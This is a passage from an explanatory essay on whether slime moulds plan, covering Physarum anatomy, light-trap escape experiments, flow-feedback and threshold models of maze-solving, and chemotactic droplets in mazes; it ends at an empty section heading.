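# Planning without a represented goal: slime moulds, other simple systems, and what behaviour reveals about concepts

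## Planning, goals and representations, and how a slime mould moves

*Physarum polycephalum* is a bright yellow slime mould that lives in damp, dark places in forests and eats bacteria and yeasts. It has no brain or neurons. In its feeding stage it is a single giant cell that spreads over surfaces as a web of tubes. It is well known outside cell biology because it does well at problems that seem to require thought, most famously mazes. When a slime mould has spread throughout a maze and there is food at the entrance and exit, it withdraws from most of the maze until one thick tube remains. *The role of noise in self-organized decision making* (Meyer, Ansorge and Nakagaki, 2017) describes how this tube traces the shortest path between the two pieces of food.

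A person with the same maze on paper would follow one route by eye, then another, and pick the shorter. Whether the slime mould also planned its route depends on what one means by planning and on how much one thinks good performance can prove. The same is true of droplets and chemical waves that get through mazes, of rats and ravens, and of artificial neural networks.

Biologists also disagree about whether to call such behaviour intelligent. Improbable Research's *Slime Molds and a double Prize winner* (2026) quotes a *Guardian* headline about a "bitter debate". Öz (2026) reports in *Slime Mold 'Intelligence' Might Just Be Physics After All* on a mathematical study that explains the problem-solving by efficient flow through the tubes. One can describe what the cell does and how it does it without settling this question.

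### Two senses of planning

A *planning-like task* is one that a person would solve by comparing possible courses of action before acting, such as finding the short way through a maze. Any system that reliably produces a good solution to such a task plans *in the behavioural sense*, whatever the mechanism. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023), a review of research on *Physarum*, similarly defines deciding as selecting one option from several on the basis of features that the organism can perceive. Reid points out that one can apply this definition by watching what an organism does, without assuming anything about how it does it.

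Planning *in the representational sense* also requires the system to choose an action by evaluating inner stand-ins for possible actions and their outcomes. Psychologists usually have this sense in mind. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, define planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and then selecting the one with the highest expected value. The usual model is a tree whose branches are the choices open at each step. With K options at each of N steps, the tree contains K^N sequences, so ten junctions with three turnings each give 59,049 routes. People don't check them all, but drop unpromising branches early and look only a few steps ahead. They do this using stand-ins, as when a chess player rejects a line of play without moving any pieces.

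Representational planning is hard to detect because nobody can watch it happen. Kuperwajs and colleagues explain that researchers mostly infer it by fitting computational models to people's choices and checking which model predicts them best. They also describe an alternative that needs no simulation, in which a system favours whatever worked in similar situations before. An observer could not tell from a single good choice which of the two had produced it.

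The jumping spider *Portia*, which hunts other spiders, behaves as if it plans its route in advance. It makes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even when the detour takes the prey out of sight, and it seems to scan the ground carefully before it sets off. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, follows the psychologist Louise Barrett in arguing that the spider uses a rule of thumb rather than planning ahead. It chooses where to move at each moment according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of view, and this happens to lead it along the most direct route. If that is right, *Portia* plans in the behavioural sense but not in the representational one.

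### The thermostat and the ball

A stand-in, or *representation*, is an inner state that stands for something else and that the system uses because it stands for that thing. To a forester, the rings in a tree trunk stand for the years of its growth, but they are not representations for the tree, because the tree does not use them as a record.

A household thermostat has a representation in this modest sense. Its set-point, say 20°C, stands for a temperature. The device compares the set-point with the room's measured temperature and turns the heating on when the room is colder. Okasha describes the same arrangement as one way for an organism to pursue a goal. The organism compares an inner state that represents the goal with its actual state, then changes the actual state to match. He stresses that the representation need not be conscious. The set-point is therefore an *explicit goal representation*,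 a separate inner state that stands for the outcome sought and that the system uses to select actions.

A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and it comes back if nudged. No part of the ball stands for the bottom of the bowl, but the bottom is still an *implicit goal*, meaning an outcome that a system reliably moves towards although no separate part of the system stands for it.

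Some philosophers would refuse to speak of a goal here. Okasha recounts how Ernest Nagel, in the 1970s, tried to define goal-directedness by behaviour alone. Nagel proposed that a goal-directed system can reach its end from different starting points and by different paths, and that it keeps going despite disturbances. The ball comes close to meeting both conditions. Nagel added a third to exclude it, because he thought that the result of a simple physical law should not count as goal-directed. Okasha judges that no version of this approach succeeds, since a system's behaviour does not settle what its goal is, if it has one. Marvin Minsky's "Intentions", a section of *The Society of Mind*, makes a related point with an imaginary program called Builder, which keeps putting blocks on top of other blocks. Minsky will not grant that Builder wants a tower unless, besides persisting, it contains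 something like an image or a description of one.

Others use the word "goal" more loosely. The philosophical paper *Goals and targets* treats a goal as the outcome to which an action is directed, and distinguishes it from any mental representation of that outcome. The term "implicit goal" follows this looser usage. A system has an implicit goal if it tends to reach a particular outcome without representing it, which does not imply that the system wants anything.

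From the outside, then, a room that returns to 20°C and a ball that returns to the bottom of a bowl look much the same, and one has to interfere to tell them apart. If someone turns the dial down to 15, the thermostat will hold the room at 15, although nobody has changed the room, the heating or the weather. The ball has no dial, so making it settle somewhere else requires tilting or reshaping the bowl. A set-point of 20 also stays at 20 if the boiler breaks and the room never gets that warm, so it can stand for a state that does not exist. Okasha raises this kind of case against purely behavioural definitions, with the example of a salmon heading for a home stream that has dried up.

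The thermostat has an explicit goal, but it does not plan, because it doesn't represent alternative actions or compare ways of warming the room. Its set-point only switches the heating on and off, so it is not a *concept*, which is a representation that can be reused across many tasks and combined with others. Someone with the concept of warmth, for example, can use it to choose a coat or to work out why the butter has melted.

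### One cell, millions of nuclei

Where might *Physarum* keep a set-point, if it had one? Its anatomy offers no obvious place.

Biologists call the feeding stage a *plasmodium*. *Physarum polycephalum*, a review by Le Verge-Serandour and Alim (2023) written from a physicist's point of view, describes how it forms. Spores hatch into microscopic amoebae, and two of these may fuse. The fused cell's nucleus then divides repeatedly without the cell itself dividing, so a mature plasmodium holds up to millions of nuclei in one continuous body. Hunger and light together can turn it into fruiting bodies that release new spores. If it dries out, it can lie dormant for months or years. In ideal conditions, according to Reid, a plasmodium can cover 900 square centimetres, nearly one and a half sheets of A4 paper. A fragment cut from it reorganises itself within minutes into a complete plasmodium, so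 the organism cannot depend on a control centre in any one place.

The slime mould's body is made of two materials, a gel and a fluid. The gel forms the walls of the tubes. It is a mesh of protein filaments that contracts through the proteins actin and myosin, as human muscle does. The fluid flows through the tubes and carries nuclei, nutrients and chemical signals. Each material can turn into the other.

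The tube walls squeeze rhythmically in cycles of about two minutes, though Reid gives a range of one to five minutes depending on the state of the organism. As waves of contraction pass along the tubes, the fluid streams one way, stops and streams back, at speeds of up to a millimetre a second. For a given length and pressure difference, flow grows with the fourth power of the radius, so a tube twice as wide carries sixteen times as much fluid.

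Le Verge-Serandour and Alim attribute the cell's net movement to several asymmetries between the forward and backward phases of its flow. More fluid flows forwards than backwards, and the front spends longer extending than retracting. At the leading edge, the forward surge probably tears the layer of gel under the cell's membrane and pushes the membrane outwards. When the flow reverses, fresh gel sets inside the bulge and anchors it. The plasmodium crawls forward over repeated cycles, at up to two or three centimetres an hour. Its front is a thin, fan-shaped sheet, behind which tubes that line up with the flow grow stronger and the others disappear.

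The name "slime mould" covers both *Physarum* and *Dictyostelium discoideum*, another organism often studied in laboratories, but the two coordinate differently. *Dictyostelium* is a cellular slime mould. Its amoebae live and feed separately until food runs out. Thousands of them then crawl together, following pulses of a chemical signal, and form a small slug and then a stalk topped with spores. They stick to one another without fusing, and each keeps its own membrane and nucleus, so coordination happens between cells. A *Physarum* plasmodium is a single cell whose parts influence one another through a shared fluid and a shared wall.

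### Towards food and away from light

Reid explains that when receptors on the surface of a plasmodium detect food, the contractions nearby speed up and that part of the cell softens. Fluid flows into the softened region, and the cell advances there. Light and certain salts have the opposite effect, so the region stiffens and less fluid enters. This is a *local rule*, meaning that each part of a system responds only to conditions at its own location.

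These effects spread because neighbouring stretches of wall pull on each other and fall into step, so a faster rhythm near food travels outwards as a wave. There is also evidence that a substance carried by the flow strengthens the contractions as it goes, which speeds its own transport. This chemistry of steering is much less well understood than the mechanics. Nobody has identified the substance, though Reid suggests calcium or ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Le Verge-Serandour and Alim add that researchers still disagree about whether calcium promotes or inhibits contraction in *Physarum*, and that recent work leans towards inhibition.

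Plasmodia respond to many cues. Glucose attracts them, but an early study found them indifferent to sucrose. Table salt repels them, and blue light repels them strongly. Green light has no noticeable effect, so it is convenient for filming. They move towards warmth, up to about 30°C. They also respond to weight. The Wyss Institute's *Thinking without a brain* describes a plasmodium that grew towards three glass discs rather than one, apparently because it could sense the pattern of strain that the discs produced in the surface beneath it.

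Cues can also conflict. Reid reports an experiment in which plasmodia could choose between rich food under strong light and poor food in the dark. They took the poor food unless the lit food was at least five times as concentrated. A person might make the same choice by weighing risk against reward. We would also expect this choice if attraction and repulsion both act on the same contracting wall and the stronger effect determines the movement, but the choice alone does not show that this is the mechanism.

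In the simplest cases, a food gradient acts on the plasmodium much as the slope of a bowl acts on a ball. Each part responds to local conditions, and the whole ends up at the food. But a plasmodium can also move when nothing in its surroundings favours one direction. The smallest ones, under a tenth of a millimetre across, stay where they are. At one to two tenths of a millimetre, a stiffer rear and a softer front appear, apparently because of size alone, and the cell starts to move. Above about a millimetre, several fronts form at once, and something has to determine which one the body follows.

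### Escape from a trap of blue light

In *Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes*, Schick, Eichenlaub and colleagues (2026) used light to confine small, starved plasmodia of *Physarum*. They placed each plasmodium on a gel and projected blue light around it, leaving a dark patch of 10 to 30 square millimetres in the shape of a hexagon, square, triangle, star or zigzag diamond. The light was weak enough for a plasmodium to cross, and there was no food, so no scent could mark the right way out.

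The 32 plasmodia behaved similarly. Each first filled nearly all of its dark patch. Then it pushed small bulges into the light all around the edge and usually pulled them back. These bulges stayed below about a tenth of the area of the network inside the patch. Eventually one bulge grew much larger, reached more than a millimetre into the light and carried a large part of the body out. In all five patch shapes, this bulge tended to leave near an end of the longest straight line that fits inside the shape.

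Long axes usually end in corners, so the corners might have been the cause. Schick and colleagues tested this with almost circular traps, which had hardly any corners, and with the zigzag diamond, whose corners are about equally sharp but lie on axes of different lengths. The escapes still followed the longest axis.

They then examined the contractions. *Physarum*'s wall darkens and brightens under the microscope as it squeezes, so images taken every six seconds show the direction of the waves. In the hexagonal trap they describe most fully, exploration lasted about an hour and a half. For most of that time the wave kept changing direction, mainly among the hexagon's long axes. One large bulge grew at 90° and then withdrew. About 20 minutes before the escape the wave settled at around 150°, and the plasmodium left at about 160°. A statistical breakdown of the contractions into component patterns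 likewise showed a changing mixture during exploration and a single dominant pattern at the end.

Why that pattern? The proposed answer is that it moves fluid most cheaply. Schick and colleagues modelled the plasmodium as a network of tubes and calculated the energy lost to friction in each tube as

D = Q²/κ + (dV/dt)²/(12κ)

where Q is the rate of flow through the tube, κ measures how easily the tube lets fluid through, and V is the tube's volume. The first term is the cost of carrying fluid along the tube. The second is the cost of the tube's own swelling and shrinking, which shifts fluid to and fro without getting it anywhere. A pattern of contraction is efficient if the first kind of loss is large compared with the second. The calculation ranks all possible patterns by this ratio, and the shape of the network fixes the ranking.

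For a plain hexagon, the ranking did not quite match the escape. The real plasmodium had a large hole in its network at the top right, and when the researchers added the hole to the model, the best pattern shifted to 120°. Combined with the second-best, at 30°, it gave a direction close to the actual escape at 160°. This is encouraging, but the model was fitted to the hole in one particular specimen, and the match requires adding two patterns together.

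 The agreement therefore supports the explanation without establishing it for slime moulds in general.

Schick and colleagues varied the shape of the trap, and both the waves and the exits changed with it. They did not change the wave's direction on its own to see whether the exit would follow, so it is unclear whether the wave determines the exit. The wave did settle before the escape, which fits the idea that sustained pumping along one axis builds up the pressure to push a large bulge through the light. But waves in *Physarum* tend to align with the longest axis of the body, and a growing bulge lengthens the body, so the bulge may also influence the wave's direction.

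Freely crawling plasmodia keep switching between patterns of contraction, including wasteful ones. Schick and colleagues conclude that *Physarum* settles on the most efficient pattern only under harsh confinement, and only after a long reorganisation. In their words, it "dynamically tests multiple configurations" before it escapes. The cell runs these tests by physically bulging into the light, which takes time and energy. A planner in the representational sense would first have tried at least some of the directions using representations of them, but the proposed mechanism requires no such representations.

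The trap's shape partly determines how the plasmodium exits, much as a bowl's shape determines where a ball comes to rest. But a ball loses energy until it stops, whereas the plasmodium uses energy of its own. In the hexagon, it pushed for an hour and a half, mostly in directions that did not get it out.

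## How a slime mould finds the short way through a maze

In the best-known experiment on *Physarum*, reported in *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth, 2000), the experimenters added food only after the organism had filled the maze. According to *Physarum Can Compute Shortest Paths* (Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma, 2011), they covered the maze with cut pieces of slime mould, which merge when they touch, and then placed oatmeal at two points. Over a few hours, the cell withdrew to a single path between the two points.

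A follow-up paper, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (Nakagaki, Yamada and Tóth, 2001), reports that the parts of the plasmodium in dead ends shrink first. Several tubes still link the two food sites at that point, and the shortest outlasts the others.

So the cell solves the maze by removing tubes. A person at the entrance has to work out where the passages lead, but this plasmodium already had a tube in every passage, and fluid could flow along all the routes at once. We therefore need to explain why the longer routes disappear.

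The slime mould usually retracts to the shortest path, but not always, and a good explanation should allow for the exceptions. *Failure to the shortest path decision of an adaptive transport network* (Miyaji, Ohnishi and colleagues, 2008) reports that *Physarum* sometimes makes a mistake in the laboratory. The example given is a "double edge", where two tubes join the same two junctions. Nakagaki, who ran the original maze experiment, was on the 2008 team. Bonifaci and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they write that the experimenters repeated the test with different mazes and that the slime mould retracted to the shortest path every time.

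### Flow widens the tubes

The standard explanation comes from Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki (2007), in *A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding*. They started from two experimental findings: tubes with an open end and no food tend to disappear, and so do the longer of several tubes connecting the same two food sites. A feedback between flow and tube width could produce both. Fast-flowing fluid drags on the tube wall, and this drag may line up the contractile fibres that make up the wall, which widens the tube. A wider tube resists the flow less, so more fluid goes through it, while tubes with little flow waste away.

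The model turns the maze into a network of tubes that meet at junctions. Each tube has a fixed length L and a radius a that can change. If the pressures at its two ends are p₁ and p₂, the rate of flow Q through it is

Q = (D/L)(p₁ − p₂), where D = πa⁴/(8η)

Here η is the fluid's viscosity and D is the tube's conductivity, a measure of how easily fluid passes through each unit of its length. (In the formula for the light traps, D stood for lost energy. The two have nothing to do with each other.)

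In the model, as much fluid must also flow into a junction without food as flows out, and a fixed total flow enters the network at one food site and leaves at the other. Given the lengths and conductivities of all the tubes, these conditions determine the pressure at every junction and therefore the flow in every tube.

The other half describes how the tubes change:

dD/dt = f(|Q|) − rD

The left-hand side is the rate at which the conductivity changes over time t. The function f is zero when there is no flow and rises as the flow does, and r is the rate at which an unused tube decays. The bars around Q mean that only the amount of flow matters, not its direction. Tero and colleagues mostly used a power of the flow for f. If the total flow counts as 1 and time runs in units of 1/r, the equation becomes

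dD/dt = |Q|^μ − D

The exponent μ (the Greek letter mu) sets how strongly extra flow widens a tube.

The model treats one food site as a permanent source of fluid and the other as a permanent drain, although the flow in a real plasmodium keeps reversing. The flow reverses within minutes but the tubes take hours to remodel, so the model uses an average flow. Tero and colleagues also ran the model with a total flow that swung back and forth, and got essentially the same results.

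Dead ends are the simplest case. Fluid can't flow through a closed branch, so the first term is zero and the conductivity decays exponentially, with less than 1% left after five units of time. Tero and colleagues checked this with a T-shaped plasmodium that had food at two of its three ends. The branch without food quickly disappeared.

### A ring with a long arm and a short one

The choice between two complete routes needs more explanation. The simplest example is a ring with food at two points. Tero and colleagues made one from a plasmodium, with arms of 42 mm and 13 mm between the food sites, and the short arm survived.

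Suppose that both arms start with a conductivity of 0.5 and that μ is 1. The arms begin and end at the same places, so the pressure difference across them is the same, and each arm's flow is proportional to D/L. The short arm's share is therefore

(1/13) / (1/13 + 1/42) = 42/55, or about 76%

The long arm carries the other 24%. In the short arm, the flow of 0.76 exceeds the conductivity of 0.5, so the arm widens. In the long arm, 0.24 falls short of 0.5, so the arm narrows. After a tenth of a unit of time the conductivities are about 0.526 and 0.474, and the short arm carries 78% of the flow. Solving the equation for later times gives these values:

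| Time | Conductivity of the 13 mm arm | Conductivity of the 42 mm arm | Flow through the 13 mm arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 99% |
| 10 | more than 0.999 | less than 0.001 | more than 99.9% |

In the equation, the long arm's conductivity never quite reaches zero, but towards the end it halves about once every unit of time.

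The long arm has to shrink and leave the short one because the pressure difference is never high enough to maintain it. An arm keeps its width only when its flow equals its conductivity, D. Since the flow is D/L times the pressure difference, where L is the arm's length, the pressure difference must equal L in the model's units. That means 13 for the short arm and 42 for the long arm. The pressure difference starts at about 19.9, which is enough to widen the short arm but too low to maintain the long one. As the short arm widens, fluid gets through more easily and the pressure difference falls towards 13, further below the 42 required to maintain the long arm.

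Each stretch of tube wall responds only to the flow past it, and nothing in the ring measures the length of either route. But that flow depends on the pressures in the network, which depend on the width of every tube. Through the fluid, the condition of each route therefore affects the others. This works only because all the routes are physically present, so the cell doesn't need to represent them.

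### How the longer route can win

The short arm of the ring was certain to outlast the long one because μ was 1. Tero and colleagues had only qualitative evidence about how flow affects width, so they also tried other values. Doubling the flow through a tube doubles the widening term if μ is 1, quadruples it if μ is 2, and raises it by 41% if μ is 0.5.

For two arms with the same pressure difference Δp across them, the growth rate of each arm relative to its present conductivity is

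D^(μ−1) × (Δp/L)^μ − 1

The arm with the larger value of D^(μ−1)/L^μ therefore grows relative to the other. When μ is 1, D drops out of this expression and only the length counts, which is why the starting widths did not matter in the ring.

When μ is above 1, a wide tube has an advantage because it is wide, and this advantage grows. A long arm that starts wide enough will take all the flow, and the short one will vanish. In the ring with μ at 2, the long arm would need to start with more than (42/13)², or about 10.4, times the conductivity of the short one. Because D grows with the fourth power of the radius, it would need to be about 1.8 times as wide. When the routes are similar in length, the longer one can win with a much smaller difference in width. At μ = 2, a route 7% longer than another wins if it starts about 3.5% wider.

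Tero and colleagues saw this happen in a simulated maze with two forks. The longer branch was 7.0% longer than the shorter one at the first fork and 4.6% longer at the second. With μ at 1.2 and fairly even starting conductivities, the shorter branch survived at both. When they roughly halved the starting conductivity of the shorter branch at the second fork, the longer one survived there instead. Raising μ made the network settle faster but narrowed the range of starting states that led to the shortest route. At μ = 1 the network always found the shortest route, but slowly. They describe this as a trade-off between speed and safety.

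When μ is below 1, the thinner tube has the advantage, so neither arm can eliminate the other. In the ring with μ at 0.5, the short arm ends up with about 91% of the flow and the long arm carries the rest. This works poorly for singling out a route, but a network with a spare connection survives a cut better.

Real tubes cannot widen forever. For this reason Tero and colleagues also tried a function that rises steeply at first and then levels off:

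f(Q) = (1 + a)Q^μ / (1 + aQ^μ)

In this formula, a is a parameter, not the radius, and it grows with the total flow. They set μ to 3 and varied a. At a = 15, a single route survived. At 22, the fork with the 7.0% difference lost its longer branch while the other fork kept both. At 27, both forks kept both branches. This matches the finding, which had puzzled experimenters, that a plasmodium keeps more connections when it has less food. When there is little food to cover, more of the body stays in the tubes, which in the model means a larger total flow.

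The experiments so far do not settle which of these rules the living cell follows. The mistakes that Miyaji and colleagues describe are evidence against the cell perfectly following a rule with μ = 1, because under that rule the longer of two tubes always vanishes. A steeper rule or one that levels off would allow such mistakes, but so would a rule with μ = 1 acting in a real tube with lumps, leaks and uneven walls.

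### A proof for every maze

The computer scientists Bonifaci, Mehlhorn and Varma proved that the rule with μ = 1 works in every maze, whereas simulations can only show that it worked in the mazes someone tried. Their proof covers any connected network of tubes, with any positive lengths and starting conductivities, and any two points as the food sites. If one path between these points is shorter than every other, the network converges to it, with the conductivity of each tube on that path tending to 1 and that of every other tube tending to 0. If several paths tie for shortest, the flow ends up confined to those. Miyaji and Ohnishi had already proved convergence for networks that can be drawn on a flat surface without crossings, with both food sites on the edge of the same region.

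The proof relies on a quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that keeps falling until the network stops changing. It is somewhat like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the ball can only go down, we know where it will stop without tracing its path. For the ring above, the quantity is the average length of the two arms, weighted by their conductivities. It starts at 27.5, falls to about 21.1 after one unit of time and 17.3 after two, and tends to 13.

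For a general network, Bonifaci and colleagues multiply each tube's length by its conductivity, add up the results and divide the total by the capacity of the network's tightest bottleneck. A bottleneck is a set of tubes whose removal would separate the two food sites, and its capacity is the sum of their conductivities. Bonifaci and colleagues then add a correction term, which becomes zero once the conductivities of the tubes leaving the first food site add up to 1. They report finding this function through analysis of parallel tubes, extensive computer simulations and guessing.

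They also worked out how quickly the losing tubes decay, provided that the flow in each tube eventually stops changing direction. At a fork, the longer branch decays at a rate of 1 minus the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. For the ring, this is 1 − 13/42, or 0.69. If one branch is only 4.6% longer than the other, the rate is 0.044, and the longer branch takes about 16 units of time to lose half its conductivity, compared with one unit in the ring. A plasmodium that followed this rule would need a long time to eliminate the longer of two nearly equal tubes, and experimenters who stopped early would still find both.

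The theorem is about an equation, and it covers only the rule with μ = 1. Bonifaci and colleagues left open whether other rules converge, including those that level off. Some of the latter cannot converge to the shortest path from every starting state. Tero and colleagues had already found that, under a rule that starts out flat, rises steeply and then levels off, either arm of a ring can survive alone if it begins with a large enough advantage.

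### The cheapest network

Solé and Pla-Mauri (2025), in *Cognition as least action*, a preprint that later appeared in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*, argue that the surviving tube minimises the sum of two quantities. The first is the energy the moving fluid loses to friction, which is Q²L/D for each tube. The second is the upkeep of the tube, which they take to be proportional to LD. Widening a tube reduces the friction loss but increases the upkeep.

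For a ring with arms a and b and a total flow I, the fluid divides between the arms in proportion to D/L. Adding up the friction in both arms and the upkeep of both gives the total cost

F = I² / (D_a/L_a + D_b/L_b) + c(L_aD_a + L_bD_b)

where c is the price of upkeep. (The preprint writes it as a product of two constants.) If the cheapest ring kept both arms, a slight change in the width of either would not alter the cost. Setting the two rates of change to zero gives two conditions:

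I² / (D_a/L_a + D_b/L_b)² = cL_a²

I² / (D_a/L_a + D_b/L_b)² = cL_b²

The left-hand sides are identical, so both conditions can hold only if the arms are equally long. If the lengths differ, the minimum lies where one arm has vanished. The remaining arm then has a conductivity of I/√c, and the cost is 2I√c times its length. With I and c both set to 1, the cost is 26 for the 13 mm arm alone, 84 for the 42 mm arm alone, and about 47 for the ring with both arms at a conductivity of 0.5.

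An arm of length L that carries a flow Q contributes least to the total being minimised when its conductivity is Q/√c, and its contribution is then 2√c × QL. Each unit of flow therefore adds an amount proportional to the distance it travels. The total is smallest when all the flow takes the shorter route, and if the routes are equally long, it is the same however the flow is divided.

So when the arms are equally long, their starting widths determine the outcome. Tero and colleagues had found the same with their equation at μ = 1, where arms of equal length keep their starting ratio of conductivities. For example, arms that begin at 0.6 and 0.2 end at 0.75 and 0.25. Öz notes that experimenters could test this by keeping both routes the same length, varying the starting widths and checking whether these predict how the flow divides.

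However, the prediction depends on an assumption about upkeep. Solé and Pla-Mauri describe the second term as the upkeep of a tube's volume, but for a given length, volume grows with the square of the radius, while D grows with the fourth power. If upkeep followed volume, one wide tube would need less of it than two narrow ones carrying the same total flow, so even equal arms would tend to reduce to one. The optimal conductivity for a given flow would be proportional to Q^(4/3), which is what the earlier model gives with μ at 4/3. At that value, a wide enough long arm can survive competition from a short one. The assumption therefore needs to be checked against a measurement of the cell's actual upkeep.

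"Least action" is a principle from physics that often lets one find how a system behaves by looking for the case in which a certain quantity is smallest, or at least stationary. In the preprint it applies to the fluid, which divides between tubes of given widths in the way that loses the least energy to friction. Solé and Pla-Mauri state that the slow change in the widths does not follow from this principle. They separately assume that the widths always change so as to reduce F, and they say that suitable choices of how readily each tube responds reproduce rules like that of Tero and colleagues.

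In the worked example of the ring, at least, the two accounts agree. As the conductivities in the table change, the cost function F falls from about 47 to 37 after one unit of time, to 32 after two, and finally to 26. The feedback between flow and width changes the tubes, and F describes where that feedback leads but plays no part in causing it.

The preprint extends the argument to branching trees, where a branch survives only if it leads to a food site, and to a square grid of tubes with food at opposite corners. For the grid, Solé and Pla-Mauri treat the tubes as so fine that they form a continuous sheet, and conclude that the flow concentrates on the straight diagonal. This step is doubtful because on a grid whose tubes run only across and down, every staircase from one corner to the other has the same length, however fine the mesh. The theorem of Bonifaci and colleagues guarantees only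 that the flow settles somewhere among these staircases, and the starting widths could decide where, as with equal arms.

A different test uses a plasmodium with only one food site. Solé and Pla-Mauri show photographs of two branches that grow out from the food in opposite directions, curve round and fuse into a closed loop. The whole network then retracts and disappears. In the model, a loop with no second food site has no source and drain to keep fluid moving through it, so all its tubes decay as a dead end does. One sequence of photographs cannot show that this is what happened, but the explanation does not require the slime mould to notice that it was searching in circles. Solé and Pla-Mauri compare the slime mould's path-finding to that of water seeping through porous ground and of droplets that cross mazes.

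### A tube that opens at a threshold

Proverbio and Giordano (2026), in *Threshold sensing yields optimal path formation in Physarum polycephalum*, derive the shortest path from a different mechanism. They start from the fact that *Physarum* often responds to a stimulus in steps rather than gradually. In particular, pressure has to reach a certain level before the gel breaks down into fluid and a new channel opens.

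They represent the organism as an electrical circuit, in which current stands for the flow of fluid and voltage for the difference in pressure. Each link between two junctions has two components side by side. One is a capacitor, which stores charge as a tube stores fluid. The other is a memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on its state. The current i through a link with a voltage v across it is

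i = M(v) + C(dv/dt)

where C is the capacity for storage and M describes how the memristor responds. In the ideal case, M is zero as long as v stays below a threshold, and above the threshold the current can rise without limit.

Suppose the ring's arms are made of one-millimetre links, each with a threshold of 1. When fluid first enters at one food site, none can get through, so the pressure builds. At a total pressure difference of 13, all the links of the short arm reach their threshold and the arm opens. The pressure then stops rising because the fluid has a way out. The long arm would need a difference of 42, so it stays closed. The numbers 13 and 42 also appear in the model with widening tubes, but here no tube has to widen.

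Proverbio and Giordano prove that threshold sensing of this kind leads to unique, optimal paths whatever the layout of the maze, and derive conditions under which alternative paths remain. No physical system can have a perfectly sharp threshold, so they consider smoother versions, such as a current proportional to (v/V)²¹, where V is the threshold. With that function, the long arm of the ring carries almost no current, but if two routes differ in length by only 7%, the longer one still carries about a fifth of the current.

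This model is further from the organism than the other one. Proverbio and Giordano call models of this type phenomenological, meaning that they reproduce the behaviour but their parameters don't correspond to measurable quantities in the cell. The circuit also leaves out the size and shape of the tubes. Still, if a sharp threshold and a gradual widening both lead to the shortest path, we cannot tell which of them a slime mould uses just by seeing it on that path.

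### What the experimenter supplies

All of these models start with a finished network, the length of every tube and the two points between which fluid must flow. People have already cut the maze, decided where the food goes and, in the original experiment, filled the passages with slime mould. As Öz points out, this layout already defines the problem that the organism appears to solve. The modellers also supply the terms "source" and "sink". In the cell, these are only two places with food, where the body gathers and contracts.

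The models do not describe how a plasmodium explores new ground or finds food. A slime mould that enters an empty maze from one end has to extend its body into passages before differences in flow can favour one over another, and it uses up time and material in dead ends. The models also leave out learning, including habituation, in which an organism responds less and less to a repeated stimulus.

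The feedback is still partly a conjecture. Tero and colleagues argued that, given the fluid's speed, its drag on the wall should be strong enough to line up the fibres, but they wrote that it remained unclear how the gel and the fluid produce the feedback. They also assumed that only the parts of the cell sitting on food generate pressure, although the walls of the tubes between them contract as well. This simplification matters little with two food sites, because fluid passes back and forth between them whatever the timing of their contractions. They warned that with more sites, the contractions at each one affect the others, so a model has to include these rhythms as well as the widths of the tubes.

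## Mazes solved by droplets, chemical waves and crawling cells

Oil droplets also took the shortest path through a small maze when Lagzi, Soh and colleagues (2010) put a source of acid at one exit, as reported in *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets*. Few people would think a droplet plans, so something else must explain its route.

### A droplet that moves towards acid

*Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm* (Adamatzky, 2016) describes the maze as about 16 mm square, with channels 1.4 mm wide. The experimenters filled it with an alkaline solution and placed a block of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit. Acid spread out of the gel and, after about 40 seconds, had formed a gradient of acidity through the channels. They then added a one-microlitre droplet of mineral oil or solvent, mixed with a fatty acid, at the start.

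The fatty acid makes the droplet move. It leaks onto the surface of the solution, where the alkali strips protons from its molecules, and the stripped molecules lower the surface tension. On the side of the droplet that faces the exit, the solution is more acidic, so more of the molecules keep their protons and the surface tension is higher. Liquid at a surface flows from low tension to high, and this flow carries the droplet towards the exit. (Adamatzky has the tension falling towards the exit, which would send the flow backwards. Suzuno, Ueyama and colleagues (2014), in *Maze Solving Using Fatty Acid Chemistry*, give the direction described here, and Lagzi was on their team.)

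At a fork, the droplet goes where the acidity rises most steeply. Suzuno and colleagues estimated these gradients with the equation for diffusion that has settled down,

∇²c = 0

where c is the concentration of stripped fatty acid, held at 1 at the entrance and 0 at the exit, and nothing passes through the walls. In a narrow channel, c then changes by the same amount over every millimetre. If two channels join the same two points, the shorter one has the steeper gradient. With the lengths of the slime-mould ring, 13 mm and 42 mm, it is 3.2 times as steep. A dead end has no gradient at all once the concentrations have settled. Pressure in the slime mould's tubes follows the same mathematics, but here no channel has to widen or disappear.

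However, the steepest gradient does not always mark the shortest route. Suppose a droplet at a fork can reach the exit through a single 10 mm channel, or through a 1 mm channel that splits into two parallel channels of 11 mm each. The parallel pair lets as much through as one 5.5 mm channel, so the gradient at the start of the second route is as steep as in a single 6.5 mm channel. The droplet will go that way and travel 12 mm instead of 10. Chemistry World's *Molecules replace mice in mazes* therefore overgeneralises in saying that droplets always end up on the shortest path because it has the steepest gradient. It also reports that they sometimes went astray on the way. Droplets of dichloromethane, a solvent, were faster but made more errors than droplets of mineral oil.

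Suzuno and colleagues got a similar result without a droplet. They dissolved the fatty acid throughout the maze, so that the acid block set up a surface flow in the channels, and sprinkled dye powder at the entrance. The dye drifted with the flow and marked the shortest path within about ten seconds. In a more complicated maze, the dye also coloured the longer routes after about a minute, and some of it drifted into dead ends. Lagzi's droplet generates its own flow while the dye only floats, but both depend on a gradient the acid has already formed, so the information about the route is in the medium.

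UC Santa Barbara's *Propelled by a gradient in surface tension, a pool of ink* describes how a few drops of soap drove red dye through a maze of milk without sending it into the dead ends. According to Fernandez, the milk already contains substances that lower surface tension, and these push back on the advancing soap, most strongly in dead ends and small spaces. Luzzatto-Fegiz, one of the researchers, says that the soap "instantly knows the layout", but he explains this by the resistance in the milk, which varies with the layout.

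### A wave that times the distance

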